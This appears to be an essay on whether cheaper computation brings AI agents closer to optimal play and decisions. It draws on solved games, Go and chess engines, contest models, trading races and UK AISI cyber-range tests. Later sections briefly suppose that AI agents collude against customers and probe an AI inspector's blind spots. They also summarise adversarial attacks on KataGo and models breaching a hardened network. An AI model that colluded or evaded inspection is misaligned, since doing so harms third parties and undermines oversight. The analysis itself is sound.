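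The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair. When one mistake makes the next more likely, as in the edited records, the agent fails sooner than the formula predicts. An agent that can correct its mistakes can complete more steps. If it catches and corrects nine out of ten, an agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 690 steps instead of 69.

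An agent's success rate also depends on how difficulty is spread across tasks and steps. If an agent averages 99% accuracy per step because it makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, it will finish at least half of its tasks however long they are. If every task contains one step that the agent gets right only half the time, better accuracy on the other steps cannot raise its success rate above 50%.

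To study which errors extra computation can remove, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same questions at least 30 times. They separated the errors that a model repeated on every attempt from those that varied between attempts. On science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, the varying errors made up a larger share of the total when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

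Running an agent several times and combining the answers can reduce errors that vary between runs, but it doesn't correct a mistake the agent makes every time. Hägele and colleagues found that combining attempts made the remaining errors more consistent. In the adding task, Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote among several attempts helped only a little, while longer reasoning in a single attempt helped a great deal. The same amount of computation can therefore improve performance much more in one form than in another.

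### What greater accuracy costs

The step formula gives the value of greater accuracy but not the computation needed to achieve it. For language models, the best-known evidence on this concerns loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Hägele and colleagues describe the general pattern as a power law, in which loss is proportional to N^−α for a model with N parameters. Loss follows similar laws for training data and computation.

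The exponent α plays the same role as k in the earlier definition of a big world. As an illustration, if α were 0.1, a model ten times as large would have 79% of the original loss, and a model would need to be about a thousand times as large to halve the loss.

If we put the same exponent into the invented price model, replacing a/n with a/n^0.1, a hundredfold fall in the price of computation closes only about a third of the gap. Making the task 58% harder then restores the full gap, whereas the original model required a hundredfold rise in difficulty.

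The same exponent would also mean that long tasks need far more computation. If errors per step fell in proportion to n^0.1, a thousandfold increase in computation would roughly double the length of task an agent could complete. Going from 69 steps to 693 would take ten billion times the computation.

Loss is only a rough guide to errors on a real task, because it averages over all kinds of text. Hägele and colleagues found that the performance of Qwen3 models on a general-knowledge test improved steadily with size, and improved fastest on the hardest questions. They also trained small models to imitate a program that solves a mathematical problem step by step. As these models grew, errors that varied between attempts came to make up most of the total error, which suggests that variable and consistent errors follow different power laws.

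### Which tasks favour which position

The convergence argument is strongest for tasks of fixed length whose steps an agent can check. For example, if a factory's agent matches ten thousand invoices to orders every month, it makes half as many mistakes each time its error rate halves, and the job gets no harder. If its errors keep falling as it computes more, it will eventually do the job almost perfectly, and cheaper computation will make that happen sooner.

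The argument that tasks grow harder too is strongest where each small extension of a task multiplies the work. At Epoch AI's rate of one doubling every 1.7 years, hardware takes about 17 years to become a thousand times cheaper, which lets an exhaustive search look two turns further ahead. If an employer asks for three more turns, the search needs more computation than the cheaper hardware provides. In chaotic systems, the agent runs out of precise information before it runs out of computation, and people can cancel any progress by asking for a forecast a few days longer.

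The third position gains the most support from cases where a small difference in ability decides the result, as in chess. A shipping company that gets storm warnings a day before its rivals can bring its cargo to safety while theirs is still at sea, even though none of them can forecast the weather a month ahead.

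## What solved games show when the task stays fixed

Board games allow the cleanest test of whether computation can close an agent's gap to the optimum, because the rules do not change, the possible positions are finite, and everyone agrees on what counts as a win. Researchers have computed perfect play for a few games and for the endgames of some others, so they can count how often a program falls short of it.

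### What it means to solve a game

Solving a game means working out the result when neither player makes a mistake. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result but no way to achieve it. For example, mathematicians know that the first player can always win Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, but nobody knows how on large boards. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the result of every possible position.

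A weak solution guarantees the best result against a perfect opponent, but it may contain no winning reply to an opponent's blunder, so a program that follows it could draw with a beginner it should have beaten. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proposed the term "semi-strong" for a solution that always supplies the best move, including after such blunders.

### Building a tablebase backwards

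An endgame tablebase lists the result of every position with a small number of pieces. Programmers build it backwards from the end of the game, a method called retrograde analysis. In chess, the program first marks every checkmate as a loss for the player to move. It then marks a position as a win if any move leads to one of these losses, and as a loss if every legal move leads to a win for the opponent. The program repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws.

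A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so tables with fewer pieces have to come first. A pawn that crosses the board turns into another piece, so tables without pawns have to come before tables with one pawn, and so on.

Retrograde analysis needs no judgement about which positions look good, but it has to visit every position. Checkers has 120 positions with one piece, 6,972 with two and 261,224 with three. With ten pieces it has 35 trillion, nearly nine times as many as with nine.

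### Checkers and Othello

Schaeffer and colleagues began working on checkers in 1989. By 1996 they had computed every position with up to eight pieces, but they stopped because the rest of the game was still too hard. When they started again in 2001, on much better computers, the eight-piece calculation that had taken seven years took one month. They finished the ten-piece tables in 2005 and compressed the results for 39 trillion positions into 237 gigabytes.

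They then searched forward from the start of the game until each line of play reached the tables. Checkers players must capture whenever they can, so games get down to ten pieces quickly. In 2007 they proved that perfect play leads to a draw. The forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions. Even with the tables included, they examined only about one in 3.6 million of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer says in IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* that a strong solution would have taken decades.

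Such a small share is enough because proving that Black can draw takes only one good move for Black in each position that can arise, whatever White plays. The proof for White works the same way. Most positions arise only after moves that are in neither side's strategy, so the proofs can skip them.

Othello has about 10^28 possible positions. Takizawa listed nearly three million that can arise ten moves into the game. He picked 2,587 of these that would be enough to prove the game is a draw if his guesses about their results were right. To check the guesses, he searched onward to positions with 36 empty squares, and a modified version of the Othello program Edax solved 1.5 billion of these. Every guess was correct.

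Edax searched 1.5 × 10^18 positions. At the speed Takizawa reports, that would take a single 3 GHz core about 1,300 years, so he used a company supercomputer. Othello has about 20 million times as many positions as checkers, but the Othello search was only about 15,000 times as large as the checkers search.

The Othello result depends on one author's calculation. Takizawa admits that he cannot entirely rule out hardware faults, although most of the machines had error-correcting memory. He has published his programs and raw results so that anyone can repeat the work.

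### What an eighth chess piece costs

Nobody has solved chess, but anyone can look up perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece set, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* on the chess website Lichess. Generating it took almost exactly five months, according to a reply on the Lichess forum.

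Chess has 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight, about 90 times as many. If the work grows in proportion and hardware keeps to Epoch AI's rate of one doubling every 1.7 years, the eight-piece set will cost what the seven-piece set cost about eleven years earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the whole game has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions. Even at the low end, it would take about 130 years of doubling before a table of all of chess cost what the eight-piece set costs now.

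In May 2026 de Man released a program that can build eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware, posting as syzygy in the chess programming forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*. One of his first tables covers a king and four knights against a king and two rooks. It took 5 hours and 40 minutes on a personal computer with 256 gigabytes of memory, but it is about 48 times smaller than the largest tables because the four knights are interchangeable, as are the two rooks. De Man estimates that the largest tables without pawns would take about 12.5 days each, and the largest with one pawn about a month.

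The full set has 2,520 tables, of which 792 have exactly one pawn. At a month each, those 792 alone would take one machine 66 years. Many of the tables do not depend on one another, so more machines would shorten this, but the results would also need 1.5 to 2 petabytes of storage. De Man did not expect a complete set before the end of 2030. Koistinen (2026), in the same *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* thread, offered to host the files and hoped to start generating tables that summer.

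Part of the eight-piece set is already available. Lichess' *Op1* describes tables for positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote until there is a capture. The tables cover about 5 × 10^14 positions and fill 63 tebibytes. These are 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach in real games.

### How close strong programs come to perfect play

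Researchers can also use tablebases to measure programs that do not use them. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Leela's neural network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who is winning. A search then explores possible continuations, mostly those to which the network gives a high probability or that have turned out well so far.

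Haque and colleagues used every position with three or four pieces in which a wrong move could change the result, excluding trivial endgames. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win. They compared a strong network with a weak one that had received only 60 updates after starting from random play. The table adds up their results for six kinds of four-piece endgame, covering 20.6 million positions.

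| Network | Search per move | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | 2,061,880 | 1 in 10 |
| Weak | 400 simulations | 171,936 | 1 in 120 |
| Strong | None | 47,581 | 1 in 430 |
| Strong | 400 simulations | 714 | 1 in 28,900 |

The same amount of search cut mistakes twelvefold for the weak network and 67-fold for the strong one, which had trained longer. With three pieces on the board, the strong network made no mistakes when it used 400 simulations. More search usually reduced errors further. When each side had a king and a pawn, going from 400 to 1,600 simulations cut the error rate in winning positions from about 1 in 9,800 to 1 in 68,000.

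Search sometimes made play worse. In one position, the network on its own slightly preferred the winning pawn move, but it overestimated a king move that only draws. Because of that estimate, the search chose the king move at every setting up to 1,600 simulations. It searched deep enough to find the win at about 2,200 simulations and chose the pawn move from 2,700 onward. In another position, both the network and the search chose a drawing move until about 12,000 simulations. In the cases Haque and colleagues examined, enough search always corrected the error.

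Harder positions can require a great deal of computation. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela failed to find a forced checkmate in a composed puzzle, a famously difficult kind of position, after examining 60 million positions. Of those, 92.5% followed one tempting move and only 7.4% followed the check that it should have played. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a game against Stockfish, another leading chess program, in which Leela missed a checkmate in five moves that an ordinary alpha-beta search, the pruning method used by older programs, would have found almost at once.

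*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish and a sample of five-piece positions. Without search, Stockfish chose wrongly in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela did so in 1.32% and 1.07%. Some of the mistakes would surprise a club player. In winning positions with a king, queen and rook against a king and pawn, 87% of Stockfish's errors came when the pawn was under attack. Both programs made far fewer mistakes on the four sets of positions that were also tested with 400 nodes of search.

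The evidence from Go is less reassuring. Late in a game, the board often divides into small separate battles, and an exact solver can analyse each one and combine the results. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared such a solver with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on 22 composed puzzles in which White can win by half a point. With 100 visits (steps of search) per move, KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 74% of them.

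Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but still solved only about 60% of the puzzles. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In one puzzle, KataGo chose a correct move after a moderate search but a losing one after a longer search. In another, it never settled on the only winning move, even in runs of more than 200,000 visits.

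Twenty-two puzzles are a small sample, and their composers designed them to be hard. But KataGo also made mistakes in some simple endgames. In matches against the solver from easier winning positions, it kept the win 90.8% of the time with 500 visits per move. Husna and Müller think the network has not learned the exact values of certain similar-looking moves and often favors a simple capture worth slightly less. A network that rates winning and losing moves almost equally gives extra search little guidance.

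### Hex boards of increasing size

The tests so far compare programs on one game at a time. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) varied both board size and computation, which comes closer to testing whether harder tasks cancel out the gains from cheaper computation. He chose Hex because its rules work on a board of any size.

Jones trained about 200 neural networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played them against one another. He also played the best snapshots against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. He set MoHex's Elo rating to zero so that an agent's rating shows how far it is below perfect play.

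On every board, agents with little training computation played no better than random. With more, they improved steadily until they levelled off at or near perfect play. During the steady improvement, ten times the computation added about 500 Elo points, so an agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. The 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

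Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. If an agent had just enough computation to play perfectly on one board, the same amount on the next size up would leave it about 430 points below perfect play, scoring about 8% against a perfect player. At Epoch AI's hardware rate, the price of computation falls sevenfold in a little under five years. An agent on a fixed budget would therefore stay about as close to perfect play if the board grew by one row and one column every five years, but would fall further and further behind if it grew that much every year.

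Jones also varied how much search a trained agent did during play. An agent with ten times as much training played equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until the search could shrink no further. This surprised him because he had expected search to take much less computation than training. His explanation is that search only has to improve the choice in one position, whereas training has to improve choices across all of them.

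### Why near-perfect play comes before a solution

A 9×9 Hex board has 17 more cells than an 8×8 one. Each cell can be empty, black or white, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of 3^17, or about 130 million. The computation needed to train a network to play perfectly grew only sevenfold. A network does not need to examine each position separately if it can learn patterns that many positions share.

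A proof must cover every reply, including those that no sensible opponent would try. Much of Takizawa's computation went into Othello positions where one side was clearly ahead. He found that he could not skip these positions and still have a proof, although a player who wants to win tournaments can skip nearly all of them.

Many positions also have several moves that keep the best result. Husna and Müller suggest this as one reason KataGo did better on their easier Go endgames, many of which had between four and ten winning moves. A program that evaluates moves imprecisely will often still choose one of them.

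Strong play can therefore come years before a solution. Chinook, the checkers program built by Schaeffer's group, was much stronger than every human player by 1996, eleven years before the proof. But it had never finished its 1994 match with Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, so perfect play was still worth having because it would guarantee that the program never lost.

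Human players also fall short of perfect play. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes that even the world's best chess players make a significant number of mistakes when few pieces remain. Analysts took about thirty years to establish convincingly that only one move held the draw in a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match.

It is easy to overestimate how close a program is to perfect play when the game has not been solved. Experts had assumed that the two best programs for Awari, a traditional African game of sowing seeds, were almost perfect. Husna and Müller report that when Romein and Bal solved the game, the programs were found to have played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. A program that beats every opponent it has faced may still have weaknesses that nobody has looked for. Opponents trained to find such weaknesses have beaten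 the Go program KataGo in most games.

### Which conditions real assignments lack

These results support the convergence argument for fixed tasks. More computation brought checkers programs from strong play to perfect play, and Hex agents to the level of a perfect program. But checkers and Hex have properties that the factory's purchasing agent cannot count on in its own task.

A chess program can use the rules to work out exactly which position follows from each move, so it can practise against itself millions of times and trust the results. The Lichess tables will also stay correct as long as the rules of chess don't change. A purchasing agent has no exact simulator of its suppliers, and even if it computed the best order for every combination of prices, its table would be out of date as soon as a supplier changed its discounts.

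Both players can also see the whole board, and a program can list everything that might appear on it. The factory cannot list every reason for a late delivery, and the agent may not see the one that matters. The factory's relationships with suppliers have no final position, like checkmate, from which someone could work backwards. Even when an assignment has a fixed end date, its value may depend on what the supplier does afterwards.

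The goal also has to be exact, and even in chess this takes some care. Lichess describes several measures of progress towards a win, including the number of moves until checkmate and the number until a capture, a promotion or checkmate. But under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A program that follows either measure perfectly can therefore let a won game become a draw. Tablebase builders can add the rule to their calculation because it is written down, but the factory's agent has only a proxy for its goal, the total on its invoices.

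## What happens when rivals get the same cheap computation

Unlike checkers, the factory's problem can change when its rivals improve. Suppose the factory's purchasing agent bids against a competitor for a scarce shipment of steel. The agent's best bid depends on what the competitor will offer, and next year the competitor can rent a better agent for the same money.

Biologists describe this situation with the Red Queen hypothesis. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed it in 1973 after studying how long 25,000 groups of organisms had lasted, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022) recounts that the fossils suggested a group's chance of dying out stays about the same through time, even though species keep adapting. Van Valen explained this by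 proposing that a species' rivals and enemies adapt too, so it has to keep improving just to survive as well as before. He took the name from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

The fossils alone do not prove this explanation, because disasters that struck old and new groups alike would also produce a constant rate. But the idea is easy to state exactly for two rivals who buy computation.

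### A contest between two buyers

Suppose two factories compete for a contract worth 100 to either of them, and each factory's chance of winning equals its share of the total computation. If the first buys x units, the second buys y, and a unit costs c, the first factory's expected profit is

100·x/(x + y) − c·x.

One more unit raises the first factory's expected winnings by about 100·y/(x + y)², so it keeps buying until that gain falls to c, the price of a unit. The second factory does the same, so they end up with equal amounts. Setting y = x gives 100/(4x) = c, or c·x = 25. Each factory therefore spends 25 whatever the price, wins half the time, and expects a profit of 25. If one factory cut its spending to 12.5 while the other still spent 25, it would win only a third of the time and expect a profit of about 21.

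| Price of a unit | Units bought | Each side's spending | First factory's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | 25 and 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.1 for both | 250 and 250 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.1 for the first, 1 for the second | 83 and 8.3 | 8.3 | 91% |

If the price of computation falls tenfold for both factories, each buys ten times as much, spends the same amount, and has the same chance of winning as before. If only one factory gets the lower price, it wins ten times out of eleven, and both spend less because the other has little reason to compete. That lead lasts until the second factory gets the lower price too.

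The rule for winning is plausible, since Jones's Hex agents roughly followed it until they neared perfect play. But two perfect Hex players who alternate who moves first will each win half their games, and a faster computer would help neither. Even odds between rivals therefore do not show that either is far from the optimum.

### The race to trade first

Traders in financial markets have been in such a race for years, although they compete mainly on speed. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive. When the price of one security moves, the posted prices of closely related ones are briefly out of date, and the first trader to react can profit from the old prices.

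In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim measured these opportunities by comparing the prices of a futures contract on an American share index, which trades in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7. Competition had raised the speed a trader needed, but the profit from a typical opportunity hardly changed.

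*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) shows who takes part in the race and who pays for it. The study uses 2.2 billion messages sent between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. These include failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data leave out. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares using ordinary data to seeing only the winner of a race.

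Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can move). The races cost about 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or £50 on a trade of £1 million. Worldwide, the sums at stake came to about $5 billion a year.

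The six firms took turns beating one another, and investors who were not racing helped pay for it. Faster computers would not have ended the race, because the exchange gave the whole prize to whichever firm came first, however small its lead.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed changing that rule. An exchange could collect orders for a tenth of a second, then process them together in an auction, so a lead of a few millionths of a second would rarely matter. In a letter to the American regulator of futures markets, Budish and colleagues wrote that continuous trading implicitly assumes computers are infinitely fast, while processing orders in batches allows for computers' actual limits. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these races would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

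The contest model gives the same result if we weaken the link between computation and winning. Suppose the first factory's chance of winning is x^r/(x^r + y^r), where a smaller r makes a lead in computation count for less. Each side then spends 25r, so at r = 0.2 each spends 5 instead of 25, and the odds are still even.

### Opponents that study one victim

A player's chance of winning does not always match its share of the computation. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. If its chance of winning had matched its share of the two programs' combined training computation, it would have won about 12% of its games.

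The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though KataGo was searching 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before the capture.

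KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from such positions. The old adversary then lost all 50 games against an updated network that searched only 32 visits per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) deliberately continued this race. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a way to win and KataGo then learned to stop it. They also trained new adversaries against the networks that KataGo's developers had already patched. The table shows results for some of the adversaries.

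| KataGo's defence | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| Practice on known traps | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

Replacing KataGo's network with a quite different type did not help much either, since a retrained adversary beat the new network in 78% of games.

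Extra search and training made KataGo harder to attack. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. But KataGo had to be ready for every variation of an attack, because the adversary could win with any one that still worked. The adversary could also adapt to a network that no longer changed. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep learning while they are under attack.

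These experiments support part of the argument that agents will stay bounded. A program can improve for years by its own measure and still lose to a low-compute opponent designed to beat it. But people who know about the ring trap avoid it easily, so the weakness comes from what KataGo learned. There is no sign that a program of its size couldn't learn to avoid the trap too.

### What rivals learn from each other

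KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, which may be why it never discovered the trap. Competing against a wider range of opponents can produce more dependable skills. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and Sakana AI tested this in *Digital Red Queen* (2026) using Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share one computer's memory and try to crash each other. They had a language model write the programs and revise them over many generations, keeping the versions that fought best.

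Researchers first evolved a separate program to beat each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs could beat or tie with 96% of the human ones. But the average evolved program could beat or tie with only 28%, because it had specialized in beating one opponent.

They then ran the contest in rounds. In each round, a new program had to do well against the champions of earlier rounds. The champions became steadily better at fighting human-written programs they had never faced, and one of the best beat or tied with about 85% of them. Training against up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest also led to 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which one program beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first.

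The improvement slowed over the rounds. The researchers estimate from the curve that best fits their data that the programs would need an exponential number of rounds to settle completely on one way of fighting. Rivalry still produced general skill. The human programs did not change, and they lost more often as the contest among the evolved programs went on.

The same thing happens when an agent trains against its own copies. It wins about half of its practice games throughout training because its opponent improves as fast as it does, so its win rate doesn't show its progress. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent this way for a strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by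 32 to 18.

### Cyber attack and defence

Computer security may now be the contest where AI matters most, because attackers and defenders can use the same models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the attackers' side by time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it at a given success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the horizon for an 80% success rate had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with AISI's November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not measure them precisely because it had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

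Such a trend doesn't show which side is winning, because the tasks stay the same while the models improve. AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, but the ones it used at that time had no active defences. A model that gets better at attacking these networks is like a chess program that gets better at a fixed set of puzzles, since neither faces an opponent.

AISI later spent five months building a stronger defence, a network called Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network was much better protected than earlier ones and had no deliberately planted way in. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that the British minister for AI said nobody had expected a model to beat it until the following year. But in December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra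 solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had automated protection, but no human or AI was there to respond to the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. It added that the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's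 Offensive Capabilities* reports.

Evidence on defenders' gains is much thinner. AISI mentions that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, but gives no figures. *PoolFlip* (2025) simulates an attacker and a defender fighting for control of a computer system. Defenders that trained against a varied pool of attackers averaged between 27 and 31 points, compared with 23.2 for defenders that trained by repeatedly finding the best response to their opponent and 13.8 for the best fixed rule. Specialists that each prepared for a single known attacker averaged 40. Practice against many rivals helped here, as it did in Core War, but the simulation is too simple to show whether real defenders are keeping up.

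In principle, cheap computation could favour defenders, who can run the same model on their own networks first and repair the flaws it finds. But the repair has to reach every machine before an attacker does. The NCSC advises organizations to deal with weaknesses within hours instead of days. If a company takes a month to install updates, its own procedures are the main limit, and a better model will mostly give it a longer list of flaws to fix. Governments can be slow too. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* notes that a national AI defence system planned by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, may take five years to build.

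We still lack a test in which both sides have current models and similar budgets. AISI says it is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which should eventually show whether the odds change.

### Whether a balance of power protects bystanders

Competition between equally powerful agents does little to protect anyone else. Some people find the Red Queen reassuring because such rivals stop one another from getting their way completely, but the contest model supports this only for the rivals themselves. Suppose a small workshop with one unit of computation competes for the contract against two factories with 25 units each. Its chance of winning is 1 in 51. If the price of computation falls tenfold for the factories, each has 250 units and the workshop's chance drops to 1 in 501, although neither factory has gained anything on the other.

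Rivals can also agree to compete less. When a unit costs 1, two factories that agreed to buy only one unit each would still have even odds, and each would expect a profit of 49 instead of 25. The agreement is fragile, because a factory that secretly bought nine units would win 90% of the time and expect a profit of 81. But agents that deal with each other every week can punish cheating. Such agreements may hurt others. For example, if the suppliers' sales agents agree to stop undercutting one another, the factory, which relied on their rivalry to keep prices down, pays more for every part.

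A balance also requires roughly equal access to computation. In the model, a tenfold price advantage raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 91%. The Go experiments show that a side can win with far less computation than its opponent if it finds the right weakness. Two agents with identical budgets may therefore be badly matched.

Competition may solve some of these problems, because people without much computing power of their own can hire AI systems to watch the others. A regulator could run an agent that looks for signs of collusion, and the factory could pay one supplier's competitor to audit its invoices. The checker does not always need to be the stronger party. KataGo's adversary exposed a serious flaw in KataGo with a seventh as much training, because it could test a frozen copy without limit. An inspector with that kind of access to a company's agent might find dangerous behaviour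 that the company had missed.

But an AI inspector can have blind spots too, and the agents it inspects have a reason to look for them. It also needs information that the rivals may prefer to keep private. Aquilina and colleagues could count the losers of trading races only because they had the exchange's own message records. No amount of computation would have recovered the failed orders from ordinary price data. An institution that can demand such records, or change the rules as a stock exchange can, has power over the contestants that doesn't depend on having more computation than they do.

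### When rivalry keeps computation scarce

Competition keeps an agent's limits binding only if the result depends on how much better one side computes than the other, rivals can match each other's gains from computation, and there is still room to improve. Bidding for steel against an equally well-equipped competitor could meet these conditions for many years. Two checkers programs that play perfectly do not meet them, because they will draw however fast their computers become. High-speed trading shows that the remaining improvement can be tiny, since the fastest firms kept paying for millionths of a second as long as the exchange rewarded them.

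Even then, the limits apply only within the contest. Suppose the factory's agent gets ten times the computation to keep up with its competitor. After the bidding closes, it can use the same capacity to plan deliveries or to bargain with a small supplier that has no agent. Its chance of winning the steel is still one half, but its delivery plans are closer to optimal and it is a much stronger negotiator against the supplier than it was the year before.

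## How far abstraction and hierarchical planning reduce a task's complexity

An agent can also get closer to the optimum by making its problem smaller. Suppose a plan has twelve steps, with three choices at each. An agent that checks every sequence must check 3^12 = 531,441 of them. If it knows three places that a good plan passes through, it can instead plan four stretches of three steps. Each stretch has 27 sequences, so it checks only 108 in all, about 4,900 times fewer. At Epoch AI's rate of hardware improvement, the computation a fixed budget buys would take about 21 years to grow that much.

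The agent has to know roughly what the right subgoals are. If it has ten candidates for each of the three places, it needs to check 27 + 3 × 270 = 837 sequences, still very few. But if every sequence of choices leads somewhere different, there are 27 possible places after three steps, 729 after six and 19,683 after nine, and the agent has to check every sequence. Splitting a plan saves work when many routes pass through a few places and the rest of the plan depends only on which place the agent has reached. Even then, the agent finds only the best plan that passes through the places it considered.

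### Why many systems divide into parts

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that most complex systems in nature and society are divided in a way that makes abstraction possible. His example is a building whose rooms are well insulated from one another but divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, although the rooms still differ. The rooms take days to even out, and predicting how they will do so requires only one thermometer per room.

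Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their totals or averages. Ando and Simon had already worked out the mathematics in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961).

The purchasing agent had to choose among 10^40 possible plans for buying the factory's forty parts from ten suppliers, because discounts and shared trucks tied all the choices together. If those ties exist only within groups of five parts, the agent can plan each of the eight groups separately. It then checks 8 × 10^5 = 800,000 plans and still finds the best overall plan.

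If there are also weak ties between groups, the agent can ignore them and still choose a plan that is optimal or close to it. Suppose these ties never change a plan's cost by more than $50 in either direction. The agent might underestimate the cost of its chosen plan by $50 and overestimate the cost of the best plan by $50, so its choice costs at most $100 more than the best.

Simon admits that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all imaginable systems. He thinks they are common in nature because they form faster, and he explains why with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have 1,000 parts each, and whenever the phone rings, the assembly in progress falls apart. Tempus puts all 1,000 parts into a single assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, which takes 111 small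 assemblies.

The table shows how many times, on average, each watchmaker has to add a piece before a watch is finished.

| Chance of a call per piece | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,300,000 | 1,170 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |

With a 1% chance of a call, Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon's rough estimate was 4,000, because he counted five pieces for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts succeed and use all ten. If calls are ten times rarer, Tempus takes about one and a half times as long. With no calls, Tempus is faster because he has no units to join.

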